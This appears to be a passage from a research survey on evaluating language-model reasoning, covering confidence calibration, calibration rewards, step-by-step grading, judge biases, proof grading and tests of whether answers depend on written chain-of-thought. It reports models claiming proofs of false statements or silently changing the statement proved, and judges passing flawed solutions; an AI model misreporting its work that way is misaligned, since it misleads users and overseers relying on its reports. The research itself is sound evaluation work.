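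Calibration also depends on how hard the questions are. Across Michael and colleagues' tests, average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%, but the models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles and underconfident on easier science and reading questions. Psychologists call the same pattern in people the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence changes less than accuracy as difficulty changes. A study that uses only hard questions will therefore tend to find overconfidence, whatever effect reasoning has on calibration.

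Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the task. A model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, predicts the age at death, and gives its confidence that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probability comes from US life tables. Average confidence was 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where the true probability was 92.0%.

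LifeEval also gives the clearest evidence for better calibration in reasoning models. Five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for six chat models. Their average scores were almost equal (54.2% and 52.8%), so higher accuracy can't account for a gap that large. But the reasoning models differed from the chat models in size and developer, and all the models were prompted to work step by step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

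### Longer thinking

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 became more overconfident as they reasoned more, especially on questions they got wrong. The models' stated confidence in wrong answers was often above 85%. Comparing wrong answers across reasoning budgets is imperfect, because extra reasoning fixes some of the easier mistakes and so changes which questions are still wrong.

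How a model uses extra reasoning may matter more than the length of that reasoning. Mei and colleagues showed models their reasoning from a first pass and asked them to reassess their confidence, in some versions by looking for flaws. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but got worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Two other studies provide little support for the claim about long budgets, although they often seem to support it. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested whether models could predict the confidence labels that scientists had attached to statements in climate reports. Longer thinking made Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels too confident. The task tests knowledge of expert opinion, and a model could fail it while judging its own answers well.

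Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose that expected calibration error (ECE) first falls and then rises as a model reasons for longer. But they tested several reasoning budgets on only one 8B model, with 47 trick questions, and its ECE fell steadily from 0.104 at the light budget to 0.050 and then 0.015 at the heaviest. They also report that the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget. The ECE values and these gaps can't both be right for the same answers, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

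### When the trace gives the answer away

The choice of confidence measure can reverse the result even for a single model. Welch and colleagues studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They scored each measure mainly by how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The table gives their results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a test of math problems with pictures.

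| | No trace | Prompted to write a trace | Version trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| Ranking by answer-token probability | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Ranking by yes/no self-check | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Ranking by agreement among ten samples | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

As accuracy rose, token probabilities became nearly useless and agreement became much more informative. Welch and colleagues attribute the first change to the trace. Once a model has written "36 − 5 = 31, so 31 pens remain", it is almost certain to give 31 as the final answer, and it would be just as certain to repeat its result if the subtraction were wrong. The probability then measures whether the answer matches the trace, not whether it is right. Michael and colleagues found the same problem when they compared token probabilities with stated confidences.

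Welch and colleagues tested the explanation on 3,900 responses to general-knowledge questions about images. They masked every mention of the predicted answer in the trace and recomputed the probability of that same answer. The ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the model's 0.50 without a trace. As a control, they masked the same number of random tokens, which raised the score only to 0.21. They held the answers fixed, so accuracy can't explain the difference. The results on MathVista were harder to interpret because random masking alone did substantial damage.

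Agreement also has limits. On a pet-breed identification test, where writing a trace slightly lowered accuracy, the ranking score for agreement fell from 0.53 to 0.26. Sampling the reasoning several times is most useful when attempts can go wrong in different ways.

### Training a model to state better confidences

Ordinary RLVR gives a model no reason to report doubt. Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence q after its answer and subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

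reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. A wrong answer at a confidence of 0.9 earns −0.81, and the same answer at 0.1 earns −0.01.

A model might seem able to exploit this by giving answers that are certainly wrong, with a confidence of 0. To see why that doesn't pay, suppose that an answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is highest when q = p, and it is then

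p − p(1 − p) = p².

A deliberately wrong answer earns 0, and any answer with some chance of being right earns more. This would not hold with a logarithmic penalty, even though that penalty also rewards honest probabilities. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the deliberately wrong answer.

On HotpotQA, RLCR had an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69, with an accuracy of 62.1% against 63.0% for RLVR. On mathematics, the best version of RLCR had an ECE of 0.10 against RLVR's 0.26. RLCR also did better on datasets outside its training, though its average ECE of 0.21 there is still high.

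Later work disputes whether RLCR improves calibration without reducing accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME. They argue that accuracy and calibration conflict whenever a model is overconfident. Right answers tend to have higher confidences, so training that makes right answers more likely also raises confidence, while calibration requires lowering it. Their remedy applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. On five mathematics tests, this matched RLVR's accuracy and reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128. Finlay and colleagues found that RLCR's accuracy stayed within a point of RLVR's on the training task, but on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, their 30B model scored 42.8% with RLCR and 59.9% with RLVR.

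Finlay and colleagues' own method, CALIBER, trains the model's confidence before reasoning to match the share of attempts that solve the problem, and its confidence after answering to match whether that attempt was right. On mathematics, the 7B model's ECE was 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best method with a single confidence. Matching the targets in this way may not be what helped there, since swapping them gave a slightly lower ECE of 0.024. But on the three tests outside mathematics, the matched version had the lower ECE at both model sizes. On those tests, the 7B model also raised its confidence by about 5 points when its answer was right and lowered it by about 3.6 points when it was wrong.

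Calibration after RLCR also depends on the model's starting point. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a round of fine-tuning on confidences before RLCR. On the 2026 AIME with a budget of 10,000 tokens, this lowered ECE from 0.227 to 0.110 at similar accuracy.

Calibration learned on one subject may not carry over to another. *TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics and found an ECE of 0.730 on factual questions. Its method, test-time calibration learning, continues training on the new questions without the answer key. It samples several responses to each question, treats the most common answer as correct, and trains each stated confidence towards the share of responses that gave the same answer. This reduced ECE to 0.290.

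The model could converge on one wrong answer and become certain of it. Zhang and colleagues reduce that risk by taking the targets from earlier rounds of training instead of the current one. They prove that their training objective differs from the ideal one by at most twice the average gap between agreement and the true probability of being right. The guarantee is therefore weak on questions where the model makes the same mistake every time.

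### Solving problems and judging solutions

Training can change calibration with little effect on accuracy, which suggests that solving problems and judging one's own solutions are partly separate skills. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (Woo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested self-evaluation in 13 models, eleven of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote two solutions to a problem, picked the better one and stated its confidence in the choice. Three larger models then voted on which solution was better. The eleven smaller models' choices matched the vote between 49.5% and 62.2% of the time, and random choices would match it about half the time.

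The models' stated confidence was almost uninformative. Over 17,420 choices on four tests, average confidence was only half a percentage point higher when a model agreed with the judges than when it disagreed. Among the 7B and 8B models, the one with the lowest calibration error wasn't the best self-evaluator either. JiuZhang3.0-7B had the lowest error, 0.209, but agreed with the judges only 51.6% of the time. s1.1-7B agreed most often but had a calibration error of 0.285.

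Woo and colleagues trace such reversals to calibration errors that cancel out when averaged. For example, a model might assign a confidence of 0.7 to every answer on a test that is half algebra and half geometry. If it gets 90% of the algebra and 50% of the geometry right, its overall ECE is 0, although its confidence is off by 0.2 in both subjects. Woo and colleagues therefore compute calibration separately for each category.

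The evidence for weak self-evaluation is limited. The larger models' votes can be wrong, and when both solutions are right or both are wrong, the choice between them may depend mainly on style. The result may also not hold for much stronger models.

### What confidence adds to an answer score

Calibration is an outcome-level measure even when the model bases its confidence on its reasoning. If a model gave 99% confidence to all four earlier responses to the pens problem, its confidence would look equally good for the sound working, the cancelling errors, the recalled answer and the bare answer. Conversely, Damani and colleagues' second model greatly improved the confidences without changing how the first model solved problems.

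A model's confidence can still reveal guessing that its accuracy score doesn't. When a model eliminates two of four options and guesses between the other two, it gets full credit for the roughly half of these guesses that are right. If it reports a confidence of 0.5 for them, users can identify the guesses. If it reports 0.95, a reliability diagram will show that answers at that confidence are wrong far more than 5% of the time, but it won't show which ones were guesses.

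Most benchmarks give a model no reason to decline a question when it is unsure. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, examines four popular tests, including GSM8K, and finds that none gives credit for declining. On a multiple-choice test, a blind guess therefore scores better on average than "I don't know". Ravikumar proposes recording right, wrong and declined answers separately, along with a calibration measure.

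One way to turn those three outcomes into a score is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering then pays on average only if the probability of being right is above

λ / (1 + λ).

With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 0.75. In the earlier example, seven of ten answers are right. A model that gives 0.9 to all ten answers every question and scores 7 − 9 = −2. A model that gives 0.7 to all ten declines every question and scores 0. A model that gives 1.0 to six right answers and 0.25 to the other four answers only those six questions and scores 6. All three models would have the same accuracy if they had to answer every question. The second avoids a loss because it is well calibrated, and the third scores higher because its confidence also separates most of the right answers from the wrong ones.

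The penalty for a wrong answer should depend on how much harm it would do in use. Ravikumar cites an index that applies a penalty of 1, and only three of 36 models scored above zero on it. Evaluations should also report how often a model declines to answer, because a model that declines every question makes no mistakes but is useless.

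## Checking whether the written steps are correct

To measure what share of a model's traces are valid, an evaluator has to grade the steps themselves. This involves many choices, even for the response to the pens problem in which two errors cancel: "3 × 12 = 35. 4 pens break. 35 − 4 = 31."

### From steps to a score

The evaluator first splits the trace into steps, usually at sentences or line breaks, which gives three steps here. The split matters because adding ten true but uninformative remarks would bring the total to 13 and make the share of correct steps much higher.

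The evaluator must next decide whether a step can count as correct when it relies on incorrect ones. The subtraction 35 − 4 = 31 follows from the two lines before it, but those lines are wrong. It passes if a step only has to follow from earlier ones, and fails if the earlier steps must also be right. The response therefore has one correct step out of three under the lenient rule and none under the strict one.

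A calculator can reject 3 × 12 = 35, but catching an error like "4 pens break" requires comparing the step with the question. A program can catch both errors if the problem is in a form it can read, as in Puduppully and colleagues' computer-generated problems. A proof checker covers far more mathematics, but only if someone writes the argument in a formal language. For ordinary prose, evaluators need a human expert or a judge model.

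Finally, the evaluator combines the verdicts. The step validity rate is the average share of correct steps per trace. The verified solution rate is the share of traces with no failed step. For N traces,

step validity rate = (1/N) Σ (correct steps in trace i / all steps in trace i),

verified solution rate = (traces with no failed step) / N.

A bare answer has no steps to fail, so an evaluator should count such responses separately and not let them pass by default.

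These two rates can be far apart. If a trace has 20 steps and each is correct with a probability of 98%, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are correct is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

If errors were independent, a model with a step validity rate of 98% would make at least one error in about a third of its 20-step traces. With 100 steps, only 13% of traces would be free of error. Real errors aren't independent, since one mistake often leads to another. For 20-step traces, the same step validity rate could give a verified solution rate as high as 98%, if the errors were all in traces where every step was wrong, or as low as 60%, if no trace had more than one error.

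The same arithmetic applies to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, again independently, will reject about a third of valid 20-step traces. A judge that misses errors will inflate the verified solution rate, so the rate is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the judge is.

### When answers and reasoning disagree

*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* scored answers and reasoning separately on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. One model attempted 160 puzzles three times each, and another judged its grasp of the concept from the reasoning trace alone. In 38% of the 480 evaluations, either the answer was correct but the reasoning was flawed, or the answer was incorrect despite sound understanding. Because this figure combines both cases, it doesn't show how many correct answers came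 from flawed reasoning. Some of these mismatches may also be errors by the judge model.

A related study, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), avoided that problem by having people classify the rules by hand. The researchers asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state the rule along with the finished grid. They treated the stated rules as good proxies for the models' reasons because the rules almost always matched the grids, even when the grids were wrong. But this only checks consistency, since a model could produce a grid in some other way and then state a rule that fits it.

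A trace with an invalid step can still reach the right answer. In *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics teachers label the steps of 100 model-written solutions to GSM8K problems. Half of the solutions contained an invalid step. The teachers also marked whether each step was relevant (it addresses a necessary part of the problem) and coherent (it follows from the steps before it). Among the invalid solutions, those whose steps were all relevant and coherent ended in the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 24% for the others. These percentages are estimates of b, the chance that an invalid trace gets the answer right. They are rough because they come from about 50 solutions by older models, but b was well above zero even though GSM8K answers are numbers that a model could seldom guess.

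### Judges that confirm the answer

Tests of judges normally use solutions that people have labelled. ProcessBench, for example, asks a judge to find the first wrong step in a solution. A weakness of many such tests is that wrong steps tend to lead to wrong answers. If 90% of the flawed solutions in a test end in a wrong answer, a judge can catch 90% of them by solving each problem and comparing answers, without reading the steps.

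In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) removed this shortcut by building solutions with flawed reasoning that still end in the expected answer. The problems came mostly from GSM8K and MATH, with some from ProcessBench. They introduced the flaws by deleting a premise from the question, shuffling the steps, removing an essential step, or replacing the argument with a circular one. Nine reasoning models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

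The models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They also caught at least 97.4% of the solutions in which both the answer and the reasoning were wrong. When only the reasoning was wrong, OpenAI's o1 caught 25.2%, GPT-5 caught 51.6%, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, caught 83.4%. Process reward models, which developers train to score individual steps, failed in similar ways.

In one failure, GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a flawed solution to a problem in which Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The solution used the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to claim that there must be 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra's explanation credited the solution with an equation that it didn't contain.

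Sun and colleagues call this an answer confirmation bias, and they tested for it on four open-weight models. They took flawed solutions that a model had passed and added 1 to the final answer without changing the steps. Depending on the model, between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts changed to "invalid". A good judge should reject the edited solutions, since the edit adds a second error: the answer no longer matches the steps. But the original solutions were already flawed, and in these cases the models objected only once the answer was wrong.

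Some of the failures may instead reflect how strictly solutions are judged. All nine models did poorly on solutions with a missing step. The 195 people in a comparison study were also close to chance on these, although the instructions listed missing steps as flaws. Overall, people caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions and solved 80.8% of the problems, a much smaller gap than the models'. However, the comparison somewhat favors people because all their problems came from GSM8K, where the models graded better than on the harder MATH problems.

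This bias affects the cases that matter most for separating answers from reasoning, which are right answers with wrong steps. Finding them requires a judge that is reliable when the answer is right. So does CoT-Pass@k, a version of pass@k that counts an attempt only if its answer is correct and its trace passes a judge.

### Judging a step only from what precedes it

One possible remedy is to hide the rest of the solution. In causal stepwise evaluation (CaSE), Do and colleagues' method, the judge receives the question, the steps so far and the step to grade. For step k, it computes

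Eval(step k | question, steps 1 to k − 1).

The judge grades each step before reaching the later ones, so the grade can't depend on whether a later step or the final answer is correct. In the pens response, it would have to grade "3 × 12 = 35" before reaching the 31.

Do and colleagues compared CaSE with judges that read the whole trace, using human labels as the standard. The table shows agreement with those labels on the GSM8K solutions for three of their seven judges, first with the whole trace and then with CaSE.

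| Judge | Relevance | Coherence | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 89.6% → 87.8% | 83.9% → 85.5% | 59.2% → 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.9% → 90.3% | 89.4% → 90.0% | 74.7% → 92.9% |
| GPT-4o | 89.7% → 91.5% | 91.2% → 90.3% | 90.3% → 92.7% |

Although Do and colleagues designed CaSE mainly to measure relevance and coherence, nearly all of the improvement is in correctness, and it is large only for the weaker judges. GPT-4o, the strongest of the seven when judging whole traces, improved little. Hiding the later steps might not help with judging relevance, plausibly because a solver may introduce a quantity in line 2 that becomes useful only in line 9, and a judge shown only the first two lines lacks the evidence that it is relevant.

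CaSE also can't fully prevent answer confirmation. The judge still has the question, so a strong model can work out the answer and check whether the steps lead towards it. All of these judges are also old models now. It would be useful to run CaSE with current models on Sun and colleagues' flawed solutions, where the bias is known to be strong.

### Grading proofs

Olympiad problems often ask for a proof, so there is no short answer to compare with a key. Graders read the argument and score it from 0 to 7 under a marking scheme.

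In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and planted errors that should lower the grade by a particular number of points, which produced 48 solutions. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical grades and 0 for chance agreement. It penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. Two human experts reached 0.76, giving the same grade to 58% of the solutions and differing by at most one point on 85%.

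No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and the marking scheme. Without those aids, the best model reached 0.53. The models mostly erred by giving too many points. In single readings with the aids, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-27B gave between 1.35 and 2.24 points too many on average, while DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 0.69 too few. Forty-eight solutions to six problems is a small sample, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make on their own.

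*QED-Nano* (2026), which trains a small model to write proofs, seems to contradict this by reporting that Gemini 3 Pro's grades were consistent with human judgment, but the two studies use grades for different purposes. *QED-Nano* compares graders with a measure that ignores constant shifts, so a grader that gave every proof two points too many would score just as well. That is reasonable for reinforcement learning, where only the differences between attempts at the same problem matter. It isn't enough for a verified solution rate, which depends on whether each proof is complete.

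The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) tested model verifiers on natural errors. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models that officially entered the contest and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. The system's own panel of verifiers had passed all six of its proofs. The official graders gave four full marks and the other two, on Problems 3 and 6, one point each. An independent jury of models had also credited the proofs of those two problems.

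The rule for aggregating grades also affects the score. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) used an all-or-nothing rule on the same contest, giving 7 points for a complete argument and 0 if any step the argument needs lacks a proof. The Nemotron system's official entry would have scored 28 under this rule. The rule is close to a verified solution rate, but it is more forgiving than Yeadon and colleagues' count of any false claim in a physics solution. In *AutoFyn*'s own runs, Claude Fable 5 completed all six problems, while the models the report places below the frontier failed Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs. A frontier model that had not written the proof audited each run, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits.

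Contest proofs are becoming too easy to separate the best models. MathArena, an evaluation platform run mainly from ETH Zurich, used human experts and a jury of models to grade proofs from the 2026 USAMO, but has since retired all its competition sets. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) gives saturation and contamination as the reasons. MathArena now uses recent research papers, and one of its tests, BrokenArXiv, asks a model to prove a statement known to be false. Any claimed proof must contain an error, so the judge only has to decide whether the model claimed a proof, without checking any steps. A claimed proof earns 0 points, changing the statement without saying so earns 1, admitting failure earns 2, and recognizing that the statement is false earns 3.

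The table compares this with two other MathArena tests from September 2026. ArXivMath scores final answers to research questions, and ArXivLean requires proofs that a computer can check.

| Model | ArXivMath (answers) | BrokenArXiv (false claims) | ArXivLean (formal proofs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.5% | 82.7% | 35.8% |
| Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 76.7% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.7% | 49.7% | 39.6% |
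| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.2% | 63.5% | 17.0% |

A model that always said it couldn't find a proof would score 66.7% on BrokenArXiv. Gemini 4 Argon scored well below that, despite beating Opus 5.5 on final answers, so it must often have claimed proofs of false statements or changed the statement it was proving without saying so. The problems differ between the tests, but a ranking by answers alone would not have shown this weakness. None of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses to the August edition claimed a proof.

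Judges are dependable when they only have to match an answer or recognize a claim, which is much easier than finding a gap in a long argument. MathArena's judge agreed with the true label on 99.65% of final answers, and with a human annotator on 95 of 100 BrokenArXiv responses.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean, a language for writing formal mathematics, removes the need for a judge. A person or model states a theorem and writes a proof, and a program checks that every inference follows fixed rules. If any step fails, Lean rejects the whole proof. When a benchmark asks for a Lean proof, scoring the outcome therefore also checks every step.

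The low scores in the last column of the table suggest that this is demanding. People also still have to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, because Lean checks only the proof of that statement. Dekoninck and colleagues have someone experienced in Lean compare each formal statement with the claim in the original paper, and they use a tool that prevents a model from altering the statement.

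The most prominent example is OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December 2026. The conjecture held that any space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it, meaning that some map between them is smooth in both directions. A single counterexample, called an exotic sphere, refutes it. An internal OpenAI model wrote six papers on such spheres, and the release included a Lean proof that the conjecture is false. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), a public build report shows that Lean accepted the proof with only its standard axioms and no admitted steps, which are gaps an author can leave with a placeholder.

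A reader doesn't need to trust the model, or a panel of judges, to accept that result. But the guarantee covers only the theorem in the Lean file, not the release's further claim that infinitely many exotic spheres exist. The Lean proof also uses a different argument from the lead paper, which distinguishes its spheres from the standard one with a tool called Khovanov homology. The Lean proof instead uses a count of objects called monopoles. Kim Morrison, a mathematician who helped to develop the program behind the Khovanov argument, noted that this argument had no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" In the same post, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison invited others to help write one.

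Even a complete formal proof does not record the search that produced it. The model could have discovered the counterexample through Khovanov homology, monopoles or some other route, and Lean would accept the same file.

### Valid steps and useful steps

Step checking has the same limit on the pens problem, where the unused steps of the recalled answer would pass checks by a calculator, an expert and Lean. A model that had memorized an entire Lean proof would also get full marks.

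An invalid trace, on the other hand, may contain the steps the model used to reach its answer. For example, a model might write, "12 is a prime number. 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 5 = 31." The trace fails because the first statement is false, yet the model may have taken its answer from the two correct lines. In the response with cancelling errors, the trace fails because the steps that produced the 31 are wrong. The verified solution rate counts both as failures. To distinguish them, a researcher has to change the steps and see whether the answer changes.

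## Editing the written steps to see whether the answer depends on them

To measure causal reliance, researchers keep the question, change the written trace, and compare the model's new answer with its original one. Small differences in method can change the result a great deal. For example, two studies put arithmetic errors into solutions to GSM8K problems. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, found that the errors cut Gemma 3 4B's accuracy from 95% to 39%. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that Gemma-2-9B reached a wrong answer after only 3.9% of their edits. The studies used different models, but they also made different edits. Aravindan and Kejriwal falsified a calculation's result in a solution that the model hadn't written, while Jia and Mu changed a number or an operator in the model's own solution.

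### Four early edits

Many later experiments use variants of four edits that Lanham, Chen and colleagues used in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* in 2023. They ran a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight multiple-choice tests, and its traces averaged only four sentences.

In the truncation test, the researchers cut the trace off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after the whole trace, the later sentences didn't change it. In the test with inserted mistakes, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the tested model continued from there. To check whether the choice of words held hidden, useful information, the researchers paraphrased the start of the trace, let the model continue and checked whether accuracy fell. Finally, they replaced the whole trace with dots to test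 whether a trace helps only because extra tokens let the model do more computation.

Paraphrased traces worked about as well as the originals, and replacing the trace with dots gave no gain over answering without one. The effects of truncation and inserted mistakes varied widely between tests. The table's last two columns give roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the edit positions.

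| Test | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Changed by truncation | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model could answer the easy science questions without a trace, and editing the trace seldom changed those answers. On AQuA, it needed the trace, and edits often changed the answer. On LogiQA, writing a trace raised accuracy by only a point, yet edits changed more than a quarter of the answers. A trace can change as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so the accuracy gain from writing one is a poor measure of how much the answers depend on it.

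### Deleting, corrupting or resampling a step

Deleting a step is the simplest edit, but the rest of the trace may still contain the step's result, as Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*. If a researcher deletes "3 × 12 = 36" from the pens trace, the next line still reads "36 − 5 = 31", so an unchanged answer is poor evidence that the model didn't use the multiplication when it first wrote the solution.

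Changing 36 to 46 and cutting the trace there prevents the model from copying the right number from a later line. The model may still correct the error by multiplying the 3 and the 12 given in the question.

A researcher can also have the model write the replacement, which avoids inserting text the model would never have produced. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this with a 14B version of DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one right and one wrong trace for each, with an average length of 144 sentences. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so the model wrote something else in its place.

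The new sentence often means the same as the old one, and such cases say little about whether the old sentence mattered. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only replacements with a sufficiently different meaning, and defined

importance = D_KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original sentence).

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. If 80 of 100 continuations give the answer 31 with the original sentence and 79 do with a replacement, the original sentence hardly mattered. If only 30 do with the replacement, it mattered a lot.

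Even this method can miss some of the answer's reliance on an idea, because the model may write the removed idea again later. *Thought Branches* (2025) calls this resilience and corrects for it by measuring the effect when the idea stays out of the entire trace.

### Forcing an answer or letting the model continue

After the edit, the researcher can ask for an answer at once or let the model continue reasoning. Jia and Mu object to asking in a separate turn because the model may solve the question from scratch. They instead cut the trace after the edited step and make the model continue from there.

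Asking for the answer immediately after a step can also hide the effect of early steps. Bogdan and colleagues tried both procedures on the same traces. Calculations had the largest effect when they forced an answer after each sentence, but when they let the model continue, the most important sentences were usually those that set a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work. One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model initially works toward 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, but the correct answer is 19 because the leading 6 needs only three. A sentence such as "let me check the leading digit" could decide the outcome without containing any calculation. If a researcher forced an answer immediately after that sentence, the model might still give 20, and the sentence would seem to have had no effect.

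The difference in procedure may also explain why studies seem to disagree about which steps matter most. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, let models continue after an edit and found that early edits did more damage than late ones. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, made models answer after each step and found that later steps had more effect on average. An early step has little effect on a forced answer if the model hasn't yet done the work that depends on that step.

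Letting the model continue has its own disadvantage, which is that it gives the model more chance to correct the edit.

### Counting only the expected change

A researcher can count any change in the answer, or only the change that the edit predicts. The share of edits that produce the expected answer is the intervention faithfulness rate:

rate = (edits followed by the expected answer) / (all edits).

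Suppose a researcher makes 100 edits like the one from 36 to 46. The model gives the expected answer 60 times, some other new answer 15 times and its original answer 25 times. The intervention faithfulness rate counts only the expected answers, so it is 60%, while counting every changed answer gives 75%. If a control edit that leaves the numbers alone also changes about 15% of the answers, general disturbance could explain the 15 other new answers. It could hardly explain the 60, because a confused model would seldom arrive at exactly 41. Yes/no questions don't allow this distinction, because there is only one other answer to change to. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane apply the same criterion to activation patching, which changes a model's internal states instead of its text.

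The answer that should follow from an edited step is easiest to compute on artificial tasks. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, had 25 open-weight models track four letters through up to 24 swaps between boxes, writing out the full arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaced one arrangement with a different possible one and let the model continue. A response counted as following the edit only if both the later steps and the answer were consistent with it. The share of responses that did so rose from 16–18% in the smallest Qwen3 models (0.6B) to 97–100% in the largest (14B), so the large models used their written steps. They also needed them, since without written steps every model capable of the task performed at chance once there were four or more swaps.

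The low rates for small models are harder to interpret. After an edit, the smallest Qwen3 base model usually went on to an arrangement that matched neither the edit nor the truth, which suggests that it couldn't do the task. Xin tried to allow for this by counting only problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to the edited one. The rate for that model rose from 16% to 39%, still far below the large models, and Xin concludes that small models rely less on their steps even when they get them right. But the restriction doesn't cover mistakes after the edit. A model that handles each swap correctly 95% of the time, with ten swaps to go, would reach the expected answer in only

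0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

of cases, even if it relied completely on the edited arrangement. A fairer comparison would be how often the same model finishes correctly from an unedited arrangement at the same point.

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) uses both a predicted answer and a control. A program changes one intermediate value in a task and recomputes the answer, which serves as the prediction. The model separately receives the original task, the changed version, and a control version with an edit that leaves the meaning intact. Responses without a readable answer count as failures. Because this choice affects the estimates, the researchers also repeat the analysis without those responses.

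Deletion tests have no predicted answer, so they need a different kind of control. *ICE* (2026) proposes comparing the effect of deleting or keeping steps with the effect of doing the same to randomly chosen sets of steps, and testing whether the difference is larger than expected by chance.

### Testing a step with and without its context

Two steps can support the same answer. If a model calculates 31 and then checks it, deleting either step may not change the answer, even though the model used both. Zhao and colleagues designed their experiment to find such steps. They estimate each step's average treatment effect, a term from medical trials for the average difference a treatment makes to an outcome. The outcome here is the probability that the model, if forced to answer right after the step, gives the answer it reached with its full trace.

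They change a step by slightly shifting its numbers, and they do so under two conditions. In the first, the earlier steps are intact. In the second, the researchers have shifted the numbers in all the earlier steps too. Under each condition,

effect = P(original answer | step intact) − P(original answer | step changed).

The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects, ignoring their signs:

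score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|).

Here are some invented numbers for a check at the end of the pens trace, "36 − 5 = 31, so 31 is right".

| | Check intact | Check changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| Earlier steps changed | 60% | 10% | 50 points |

With the earlier steps intact, the model already has a 31 to rely on, and the check adds only 5 points. A deletion test would measure only this effect, which might lead readers to classify the check as decorative, meaning that it had almost no influence on the answer. When the earlier numbers are wrong, the check adds 50 points. Its score is (0.05 + 0.50)/2 = 0.275, so it isn't decorative.

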